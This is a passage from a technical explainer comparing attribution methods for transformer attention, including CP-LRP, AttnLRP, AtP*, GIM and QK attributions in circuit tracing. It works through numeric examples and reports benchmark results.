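The headline comparison changes more than the attention rule, however, since AttnLRP also uses the half rule in gated MLPs and passes credit through the expert router. An ablation introduced these changes one after another:

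| Where AttnLRP replaces CP-LRP | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Attention and gated MLPs | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| Attention, gated MLPs and router | – | – | 0.96 | – |

Tracing through the attention pattern helped every time, but it accounted for only about half of the total gain on Llama 2 and somewhat less on Mixtral.

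The choice hardly mattered for image models. On one of them, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and CP-LRP scored 6.06 when both used the same rule for reducing noise in the linear layers. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in image models when speed matters.

### Finding the subject of a verb

A deletion test measures whether the model's output changes. Arras and colleagues instead checked whether the credit goes to the word that should matter grammatically. They took about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia in which at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The methods had to explain why a model preferred one verb form to the other, and the correct answer was the subject.

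The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank. A method scores 1 on a sentence if the subject has the most credit of all tokens, ½ if it comes second, ⅓ if it comes third, and so on. In this table, LRP is Ali and colleagues' method with the pattern held fixed:

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.637 | 0.705 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.521 | 0.580 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 |
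| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 |

Both methods that hold the attention pattern fixed beat AttnLRP on GPT-2 but lose to it by a wide margin on Llama. These results hold for both sizes of each model family, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance. Arras and colleagues could not explain it.

Part of the explanation may lie outside attention. LRP and AttnLRP also treat products outside attention differently, including those in gated MLPs, which Llama has and GPT-2 doesn't. In the Llama 2 ablation, the rule for gated MLPs mattered about as much as the rule for attention. But AttnLRP also leads on BERT, which has no gated MLPs.

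A method that follows the attention weights may also credit the token that marks the start of a text, since idle heads tend to attend to that token. CP-LRP did so in the Everest example, as did ALTI-Logit in sample sentences from Llama-3.2-1B. BERT and Llama inputs contain such a token, but GPT-2's standard tokenizer doesn't add one.

The scores are compatible with this guess. LRP placed the subject among the top two tokens about as often on Llama-3.2-1B (69% of sentences) as on GPT-2 small (74%). But its reciprocal ranks imply that the subject came first in at least half of the sentences on GPT-2 small and in at most 38% on Llama. Rerunning the benchmark without crediting special tokens would show whether they were outranking the subject.

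The benchmark scores also depend on correct labels. Ferrando and colleagues had run a similar test, but they marked the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. They reported a score of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, while Arras and colleagues found 0.81. The gap caused by this labeling error is larger than most of the differences between methods in the table.

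Even with correct labels, the benchmark may be unfair to a method that traces through the attention pattern. A head can attend to the subject because of a query from the last word before the verb. A method that traced this routing accurately would give that word some credit, and the benchmark would lower the method's score for it.

### When the order of multiplication changes the credit

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found a more basic problem with the half rule. Suppose a network multiplies three numbers, x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4, to get 24. It can do so in two orders:

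| Order of calculation | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Credit to x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ × x₂) × x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁ × (x₂ × x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The function is the same, but the half rule gives more credit to whichever number is multiplied in last. AttnLRP's rule therefore violates *implementation invariance*, the principle that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

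The half rule is a special case of a rule that divides credit equally among any number of factors. Applied to all three numbers at once, the general rule would give each of them 8. Applying it in steps causes the problem, because someone has to choose the steps.

The rule behind CP-LRP avoids this particular problem. If x₃ is the content and the other two numbers are control signals, x₃ gets all 24 under either order. But someone has to label x₃ as the content, as with any gate.

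You et al. then tried AttnLRP on a real but tiny network. Without a softmax, attention is a product of queries, keys and values. The network can multiply queries by keys first, as a standard transformer does, or keys by values first, which takes less computation for long sequences. They built both versions with the same weights, so that both computed the same function, and trained them to recognize handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. The credit AttnLRP assigned to the pixels had a correlation of only 0.79 between the two versions.

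Neither set of credits was related to the effect of removing single pixels (their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical credits for both versions, as it must, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. So a method can satisfy implementation invariance and still poorly predict the effect of removing a pixel.

A standard transformer has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping. The experiment shows that the half rule depends on how a network carries out its calculation, but it doesn't show how much this distorts explanations of ordinary language models.

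### Agreement with leave-one-out

To compare the two methods on a realistic model, You and colleagues used BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer from 2018, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They masked one token at a time, recorded how much the model's score for its prediction changed, and correlated these changes with each method's credits. On single sentences from reviews (the SST dataset), the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full reviews (IMDB), it was 0.26 and 0.25, so holding the pattern fixed had almost no advantage there.

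They also mixed the methods by holding the pattern fixed in some layers and tracing through it in the rest. These are the correlations with leave-one-out:

| Layers with the pattern held fixed | Single sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

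You and colleagues conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers. The results on single sentences fit this conclusion, since holding the pattern fixed in the upper half of the network worked even better than holding it fixed everywhere. The results on full reviews fit less well, because holding the last three layers fixed lowered the correlation, and the best results came from tracing through those layers while holding most of the earlier ones fixed. The middle layers are the only ones where a fixed pattern worked better on both datasets.

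On deletion tests, AttnLRP scored 0.83 on single sentences and CP-LRP scored 0.79, a gap too small to rank them. On full reviews, CP-LRP scored higher, at 6.75 compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP. If CP-LRP traces through the attention pattern in only the first layer, its single-sentence score rises from 0.79 to 0.98, a much larger change than the 0.04 gap between the two methods.

Leave-one-out itself scored 3.14 on the full reviews, less than half the score of either method. A long review often contains several words of praise, so removing one may change little even if the prediction depends on them together. Agreement with leave-one-out therefore doesn't guarantee a good explanation, particularly for long texts. Masking can also produce inputs unlike any the model saw in training, as You and colleagues acknowledge.

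### What a deletion test measures

Removing a word from the input takes away its content and also causes the model's heads to redistribute their attention among the remaining words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, separate these effects with two versions of the removal test. Under *dynamic routing*, the model recalculates its attention patterns after the removal. Under *fixed routing*, it keeps the patterns from the original run, so the output changes mainly because of the missing content.

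The two choices give different results for the two-position head. If the pattern stays fixed, removing the second position doesn't change the output, because that position's value is 0. If the head recalculates the pattern, the attention that the second position had drawn moves to the first, and the output rises from 3 to 4.

| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removal, fixed routing | 3 | 0 |
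| Effect of removal, dynamic routing | 3 | −1 |
| Credit under CP-LRP | 3 | 0 |
| Credit under AttnLRP (value and key) | 1.71 | 0 |

CP-LRP matches the fixed-routing test exactly because a head with a fixed pattern is a weighted sum, and the rule for weighted sums is exact. AttnLRP is meant to capture the routing as well, but here it misses the effect of the second position because its softmax rule multiplies by a score that is 0.

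CP-LRP, which holds the attention pattern fixed, can do better than AttnLRP, which traces through it, even when a test lets routing change. You et al. let BERT recalculate its attention after each masking, and CP-LRP still agreed better with the outcome on single sentences. This is probably because AttnLRP includes the effect of routing but estimates it only roughly. It uses the slope of the softmax at the current scores, which describes small changes, whereas masking removes a word altogether. Leaving out the effect of routing can do less harm than estimating it badly. On Llama, tracing gave better results in both the deletion tests and the subject-verb benchmark, so the approximation evidently isn't always bad.

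Huang and Chan tested newer and larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with a further test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. They didn't include CP-LRP or AttnLRP, but their results give reason for caution about deletion tests in general. One existing deletion test used each word's credit as the probability of keeping it. On film reviews, random credits scored 0.132 and integrated gradients 0.089, because random credits kept about 80 words on average and integrated gradients about 18. When Huang and Chan made every method keep the same number of words, most methods beat random credits only when more than half of the text remained. Running CP-LRP and AttnLRP through both of their routing tests on the same Llama model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the question being asked and how much from the softmax approximation.

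Even if CP-LRP scored better, it wouldn't be informative about routing, because it always gives a head's query zero credit. In the Aunt Sally example, it could never credit the second "Aunt" for directing a head's attention to "Sally". A word that gets little credit under CP-LRP may therefore still have determined where the model attended.

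## Why do gradients and single ablations miss attention scores that matter?

CP-LRP gives attention scores no credit, so a method meant to explain routing has to trace through the attention pattern and estimate how much each score affects the output. It can use the score's gradient, as AttnLRP does, or ablate the score, which is leave-one-out applied to a part inside the model. Both estimates can be close to zero even when the output depends on the score.

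The gradient takes only a few lines to derive. Let z be the model's output, and let g(j) be the rate at which z rises with the attention weight on position j, which depends on the value vector there. Raising the score at j raises the weight at j and lowers every other weight:

```
∂a(j)/∂c(j) = a(j) × (1 − a(j))
∂a(k)/∂c(j) = −a(j) × a(k),   for k ≠ j
∂z/∂c(j)    = a(j) × ( g(j) − Σ_k a(k) g(k) )
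```

The sum in the last line is the attention-weighted average of g over all positions. A score's gradient is therefore its attention weight times the difference between g at its own position and that average. In the two-position head from earlier, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the values are 4 and 0, so the average is 3 and the gradient of the first score is 0.75 × (4 − 3) = 0.75.

### Saturated attention

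This gradient is tiny when a weight is close to 0, and also when it is close to 1, since the position then makes up nearly the whole average. Suppose the same head has scores of 5 and 0, which give weights of 0.993 and 0.007. Lowering the first score from 5 to −5 swaps the two weights, and the output falls from 3.97 to 0.03. Extrapolating from the gradient at the starting point gives a fall of only 0.27.

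In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda traces the problem to the softmax, which is an S-shaped function of any one score when the others are held fixed. The curve is flat at both ends, so the slope at one end is a poor guide to the effect of moving to the other.

The problem matters because researchers use gradients as a substitute for interchange interventions, since gradients take less compute. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all of their effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by its gradient. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

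Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared these estimates with the measured effects in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. On a test pair with one prompt about Barcelona and Spain and another about Beijing and China, attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large effects. Replacing these queries and keys often changed an attention weight a great deal, as one would expect if saturation caused the low ranks.

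Their corrected method, AtP\*, computes the softmax step exactly and uses gradients only for what comes after it. For a query, it combines the query from the other prompt with the original keys, recomputes the attention pattern, and multiplies the change in each weight by g. In the example, the weights change by −0.987 and +0.987 and the values are 4 and 0, so the estimate is −3.95, which is correct. For a key, it repeats this calculation for every later position that can attend to it. The correction for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes, and it removed many of the errors on the Barcelona pair.

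(AtP\* also has a fix for a problem unrelated to saturation. A component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its effect through later layers, so a small error in either one can hide the total. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates.)

Integrated gradients are another remedy for saturation. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes EAP-IG, the usual version for internal connections, which follows a straight line between the two sets of input embeddings. In the example, averaging the slope over every score between 5 and −5 gives exactly the right answer. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the gradients, because many of the steps along a straight line can still fall in flat regions.

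### Attention self-repair

When an attention pattern is saturated, an ablation still shows the effect that the gradient misses. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) identified a case where the ablation fails too. Suppose a head attends equally to two positions that carry the same information, such as two mentions of a name, and ignores a third. The weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0.

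| Scores removed | Weights afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Ablating one score makes the softmax shift its weight to the other mention, so the output stays the same. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. The gradient for each score is also zero, because the value at each of the two positions equals the average: 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. AttnLRP uses the same slope at the softmax, so it also assigns zero relevance to both scores. Earlier computations that made the two keys match the query therefore get no credit through these scores either.

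Gradients and single ablations do detect the effect of the values. With the attention pattern held fixed, setting either of the first two values to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. An attribution method can therefore credit both mentions for their content but completely miss why the head attended to them.

In the opening example, leave-one-out credited the gate and the signal each with the whole product because the output needed both. Here it gives each score too little credit because either one is enough.

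AtP\* solves only part of this problem. If the other prompt's query matches neither mention, both weights fall together, and AtP\* captures the full effect by recomputing the softmax. Replacing a single key still has no effect, and AtP\* correctly estimates zero. But for an earlier component that helped write both keys, AtP\* still relies on the ordinary gradient, which is zero.

Whole heads can hide each other's effects in a similar way. In GPT-2 small, when researchers ablate some of the heads that copy a name to the end of a sentence, backup heads take over. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single replacement measures a component's own effect plus its interaction with the rest of the model. For the backup heads, this interaction is negative and hides most of their effect.

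The same arithmetic applies to the two mentions. In a run where both scores are low, restoring one raises the output from 0 to 1, so its own effect is 1. The interaction is −1, so ablating one score in the normal run doesn't change the output. However, restoring components one at a time misses those that work only in combination. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found such cases among the heads that detect repeated names.

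### A softmax with a raised temperature

Edin and colleagues change only the backward pass. The model runs normally, but before computing gradients they recalculate the attention weights with a temperature T, which divides every score:

```
a′(j) = exp(c(j)/T) / Σ_k exp(c(k)/T),   with T = 2
```

A temperature above 1 makes the attention weights more even. Positions that had almost no weight now contribute more to the average, so if their content differs from that of the redundant positions, the gradients of the redundant scores are no longer close to zero.

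Suppose the three scores are 4, 4 and 0, and the values are again 1, 1 and 0. This is the effect of lowering scores from 4 to 0:

| Change | Fall in the output |
|---|---|
| First score alone, measured | 0.01 |
| First and second together, measured | 0.32 |
| First and second together, ordinary gradient | 0.04 |
| First and second together, gradient with T = 2 | 0.24 |
| First and second together, gradient with T = 3 | 0.41 |

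Raising the temperature brings the estimate much closer to the joint effect, but T = 2 is too low here and T = 3 is too high. With scores of 8, 8 and 0, the estimate at T = 2 is only 0.07, while the true joint effect is 0.33. The best temperature depends on how far apart the scores are, which varies across a model's heads and positions.

To test the idea on real models, Edin and colleagues took the 1% of attention weights that contributed most to the output. They counted a pattern as self-repair if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the values of g at those positions were nearly equal. They found cases in every input, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Llama-3.2 1B computes more than 100,000 attention patterns for a text of a few hundred words, so these cases are a small fraction of the total, but they are among those that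 matter most for the output.

They then removed the two highest scores in each of these patterns, first separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, and the raised-temperature gradient tracked the joint effect more closely than the ordinary gradient did. Similar tests with three scores gave the same result. Because the selection rule picks patterns where the ordinary gradient must be small, the tests don't show how accurate the raised-temperature gradient is elsewhere. In the two-position head, which has no redundancy, T = 2 raises the gradient of the first score from 0.75 to 0.93.

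### One input in both factors

Gradients can also overstate an input's effect. Suppose a network computes 4X × 5X and X = 3. The product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting X to zero lowers it by 180. But the gradient is 40X = 120, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives 360. This estimate is twice the true effect because it adds the drops from zeroing each factor while the other keeps its original value.

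Edin and colleagues divide the gradient by two at every such product, which gives the correct 180. They do this where attention weights multiply values, where queries multiply keys, and where the gate multiplies the signal in an MLP. AttnLRP uses the same equal split.

Halving the gradient estimate gives the exact change only under certain conditions. If X falls from 3 to 1, the product falls by 160, but the halved estimate is 120. Halving also fails when a change affects only one of the factors. If only the 12 falls to zero, the product falls by 180, which matches the ordinary gradient estimate, while the halved estimate is 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse for a component that affects the query more than the key, or the reverse. Such uneven effects may be common, because queries and keys usually come from different positions.

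Their last change holds the divisor in normalization layers fixed, as CP-LRP and AttnLRP do. Otherwise, removing one component shrinks the divisor and makes everything else grow. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). Removing the component that wrote the 4 leaves (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0). The first entry rises from 0.6 to 1 even though its input is still 3, and this increase can compensate for the missing component. With the divisor fixed at 5, the result is (0.6, 0).

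The ordinary gradient has a related flaw. It is zero along the vector's own direction, because making the vector longer or shorter doesn't change the normalized result. Nanda thinks it is reasonable to treat the divisor as a constant if the model uses normalization only to keep the vector at a standard size, but not if the model also uses normalization to compute something.

The divisor is a kind of gate, since it scales everything that passes. GIM (short for "gradient interaction modifications"), which combines the three changes, therefore holds one control signal, the divisor, fixed and traces through another, the attention pattern. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead holds both fixed and halves the gradient only in gated MLPs. Fixing the attention pattern avoids self-repair in the softmax, but it also means the method can't explain the pattern.

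### Results on circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well a method finds the parts of a model that produce a behavior. The method ranks the connections between components. The benchmark then keeps the highest-ranked connections, replaces the values of the rest with values from a different prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams made notable gains on this test by combining several methods and using regularization.

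The main score, CPR, averages the surviving preference over circuits of different sizes, where 1 means as much as in the full model. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Edin and colleagues reported results for GPT-2, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 on tasks that included arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. These are the averages over 11 combinations of model and task:

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
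|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG (gradients averaged along a path) | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM had a higher CPR than EAP-IG in all 11 combinations. Three combinations also had results for actual interventions on single connections. GIM beat these interventions in the two with Qwen-2.5 (2.02 against 1.21, and 2.47 against 0.85), but did slightly worse on GPT-2 (2.24 against 2.30). Single interventions are therefore probably an unreliable guide to which components work well together, since an approximation could hardly beat them otherwise.

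A CPR above 1 means the selected circuit favors the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. A method can achieve this by leaving out components that work against the answer. CMD measures how far the circuit is from the full model in either direction, and GIM has no advantage on this metric. Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed because it ranks components by the size of their effect and ignores the sign, which penalizes methods that correctly identify harmful components. They suggest GIM leads on CPR because it distinguishes helpful components from harmful ones.

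In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) also question CPR, because very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor results at others and large circuits dominate the average. Their method leads the benchmark's official ranking with a score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns its attribution scores by training, replacing many components at once at each step, so it doesn't need a special rule for redundancy. In their comparison, its rankings differed from those of weaker gradient methods on MLPs, not on attention heads. A better score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method handles attention scores better.

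### How much the temperature contributes

Edin and colleagues also tested GIM on input words, using six datasets that covered question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. They ran deletion tests that replaced words with spaces, and they reported the two orders of deletion separately: most important words first (*comprehensiveness*) and least important first (*sufficiency*). I averaged their results over the five Llama and Qwen models for which they had scores for AttnLRP:

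| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.36 |

GIM and AttnLRP are both far ahead of the older methods and close to each other. Since AttnLRP already splits products equally and holds the divisor fixed, the raised temperature is the main thing that GIM adds. An ablation study on five models, this time including Gemma-2 2B, points the same way. These are again my averages over the six datasets:

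| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the raised temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the fixed divisor | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without the division by two | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Of the three changes, only the raised temperature targets attention self-repair, and it makes by far the smallest difference. Edin and colleagues ran this study on input words because it takes less computation. They expect the improvements to carry over to circuits, which is plausible because the gradients are the same, but the large gain on CPR could come mostly from the other two changes.

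The choice of T = 2 has no theoretical basis. Edin and colleagues picked it because it worked well for Gemma-2 2B on two of the six datasets. When they later tried temperatures from 1 to 100, the best value varied with the model and dataset. On Twitter posts, increasing T from 1 to 2 raised comprehensiveness for Llama-3.2 1B from 0.64 to 0.68 but lowered it for Qwen-2.5 1.5B from 0.78 to 0.76.

The joint effect, even if estimated perfectly, is the right one to report only when the redundant scores change together. This happens, for example, when removing an earlier head that marks both mentions of a name lowers both scores. If only one mention changes, the other takes over, and the ordinary gradient of zero is correct. GIM always assumes that the redundant scores change together. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive, because the number of paths from an early component to later scores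 grows exponentially with depth, so it is hard to know which scores a change will reach.

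## How can an explanation show why a head attended where it did?

A better gradient can show how much an attention score matters, but not what produced the score. To explain why a head attended to "Sally", a method has to identify the information at the two positions that made the query match the key.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deliberately left this question out. They draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt, which traces the model's output back to the input through a network of nodes and edges. Most of the nodes are *features*, directions in the model's activations that often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as a particular name. The features come from a transcoder, a second network that the researchers trained to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs with only a few units active at a time. An edge shows how much one feature contributed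 directly to another:

```
edge(s→t)          = f_s × w(s→t)
input to feature t = Σ_s edge(s→t)
```

Here f_s is the strength of the source feature, and w(s→t) sums over every direct route from s to t, including routes through the OV circuits of attention heads. The edges add up to the target feature's whole input only if everything between the features is linear. To make it linear, the researchers replace the MLPs with a transcoder and hold the attention patterns and normalization divisors fixed.

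Suppose a head gives a position an attention weight of 0.75 and the value there is 4. If the weight is fixed, doubling the feature that produces the value doubles the position's contribution from 3 to 6. If the same feature also raises the attention score, doubling it changes the weight too, so the contribution no longer grows in proportion to the feature.

Keeping the graph linear means it shows which information moved between positions but not why, as in the Aunt Sally example. Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and to a feature on the tokens that follow it, but it doesn't show how the model selected 1945.

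A word can even be almost absent from the graph. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", a model completes the acronym with "DAG", but the graph shows little influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word acts mainly by changing attention patterns. If so, the graph misses its influence in the same way that CP-LRP misses the influence of queries.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

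Kamath and colleagues fill this gap with what they call *QK attributions*. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, and each of these is a linear function of the residual stream at its own position. If the residual stream is a sum of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features:

```
x(t)   = Σ_m f_m u_m + error
x(i)   = Σ_n f_n u_n + error
c(t,i) = Σ_m Σ_n f_m f_n M(m,n) + terms with a bias or an error
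M(m,n) = (u_m W_Q) · (u_n W_K) / √d
```

The vector u_m is the direction of feature m, and M(m,n) measures how strongly this head matches feature m in the query with feature n in the key. Suppose the query position has features A and B with strengths 2 and 1, and the key position has features C and D with strengths 3 and 1. These are the four terms, with invented values for M:

| Pair | M | Contribution to the score |
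|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| B and D | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The match between A and C contributes nearly all of the score of 2.9. In a real model, a hundred active features at each position would give 10,000 pairs, so Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by size and examine the largest.

It matters which query feature pairs with which key feature, and a single total for each feature would hide this. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off at "Aunt Mary", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". Two matches raise the attention score. One pairs "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key, and the other pairs a feature for names of aunts and uncles in the query with the same feature in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-and-uncle feature, contribute little.

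### Finding the heads that matter

A model has many heads, and most of their scores have little to do with any given answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph. For a source feature s at position i and a target feature r at position t, the *head loading* of head h is:

```
loading(h) = f_s f_r × ( u_s W_V W_O · u_r ) × a_h(t,i)
```

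The middle factor measures how much of the target feature the head's OV circuit writes when it reads the source feature. The last factor is the head's attention weight. Head loadings thus use the OV circuit to find the heads that carried an edge, and QK attributions then explain why those heads attended to that position.

This works only if information passes through one attention layer per edge. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, an edge can span many layers, and the information can pass through several heads along it. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a route can use one head in each layer or skip the layer, so five layers allow 13⁵ routes, or about 370,000, before counting the positions at which a route could stop. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features.

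Kamath and colleagues avoid this by splitting every route at every layer. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. This network rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, and edges join only features in adjacent layers. Several heads in one layer can still share an edge, but a chain of heads across layers appears as a chain of edges with readable features in between.

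With this change, the edges that run through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand, because these features describe the residual stream and don't replace the MLPs. Two other designs attached features to the attention layers, but their errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graphs.

### Changing the reason for attending

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt" respond to any name and, more specifically, to the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues picked the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, and reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" feature on "Sally". They made the change only where these heads compute their keys, so the values stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

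The feature on "Sally" also needs an explanation, because the name alone isn't enough to tell that she is an aunt. Earlier heads had copied this information from the first "Aunt". Their scores came mostly from matches between "first name" features in the query and "title preceding name" features in the key.

The researchers probably had to change so many heads because other heads compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they had to change fewer than half as many.

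In the multiple-choice question, the attention scores depend on "correct answer" features in the key. Part of the query's contribution is a constant bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or C. They report that the model's answer changed in ways that confirmed the mechanism. But they could not determine how the model recognizes 1945 as correct, because error terms obscure the inputs from other tokens.

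Each of these case studies covers a single prompt, and a label that fits one prompt can be too narrow. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined the head for multiple-choice answers across a broad sample of text, and none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The OV circuit always copied whatever the head attended to, while the QK circuit matched "about to produce content of this kind" with "content marked as relevant" in settings that included dialogue and sentiment labels. The researchers think this may be one general behavior, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test.

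Attributions for single prompts can also fail to show the limits of a rule. Another head in the same model attends between the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". When Luger and colleagues tested every year from 1000 to 1999, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The attributions for individual examples pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the last three digits, which suggests that the head handles all of these years.

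### Heads that compare

When asked to answer yes or no, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the mechanism they expected, in which the model works out the color of a banana and then compares it with the color in the question.

The "Yes" traces back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features get strong input from the word "banana", mainly from features for "banana" and for nouns in general. The features differ somewhat between the two prompts, but those differences don't explain the answers. The answers differ because different heads carry the information. *Concordance heads* attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and *discordance heads* do so when they clash. Pairing "yellow" with "banana"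 raises the attention score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, and "red" does the reverse.

To test this, the researchers started with the true statement, then strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind also changed the answer.

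The same heads seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", they compare a feature for numbers five apart with the "5" in the sum, and Kamath and colleagues again saw no clear sign that the model first calculates 23. The heads' weights also fit this account, and testing them doesn't depend on the features. The eigenvalues of the matrix that compares queries with keys tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads.

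The word "banana" supplies similar content in both prompts, and the result of the comparison is encoded in which of these heads attend to it. Each kind of head then writes a different result into the residual stream, so later layers receive the routing decision as content. An attribution that held the attention patterns fixed would credit "banana" for the answer but would give the color no credit for its part in the match.

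Luger and colleagues found another head that responds to a mismatch. They tested it on 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the average is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for a country and foreign cities. The head therefore singles out the foreign city by suppressing attention to the country's own cities.

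In ordinary text, this head's behavior is much harder to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The QK attributions showed that the position of "a" carried a feature for Zambia, which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. An attention pattern shows only which position a head attended to, and the word at that position may have little to do with why the head attended there.

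### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain a score, but a head's output depends on the attention weights after the softmax. In the two-position head from earlier, a score of 1.1 gives the first position a weight of 0.75 because the other score is 0. If the other score were 3, the first position would get only 0.13, even though its own score and the feature pairs behind it would be the same. A pair of features that adds 2 to the score at every position looks important in the list but doesn't change the attention weights.

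Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they must search by hand for the matches that kept a head away from other positions. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. Studying one pair of positions at a time would not reveal such a rule.

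The analysis of "Aunt Sally" also leaves out word order, but if a text mentions two aunts, the more recent one may be the better guess. Many models encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on where it is in the text. The attention score then depends partly on the distance between the query and the key, even if no feature at either position represents that distance.

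### Signals that cause attention

A different approach includes the other positions from the start and doesn't need trained features. Any head's query-key matrix can be written as a sum of simple channels, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

```
W_Q W_Kᵀ = Σ_k σ_k p_k r_kᵀ
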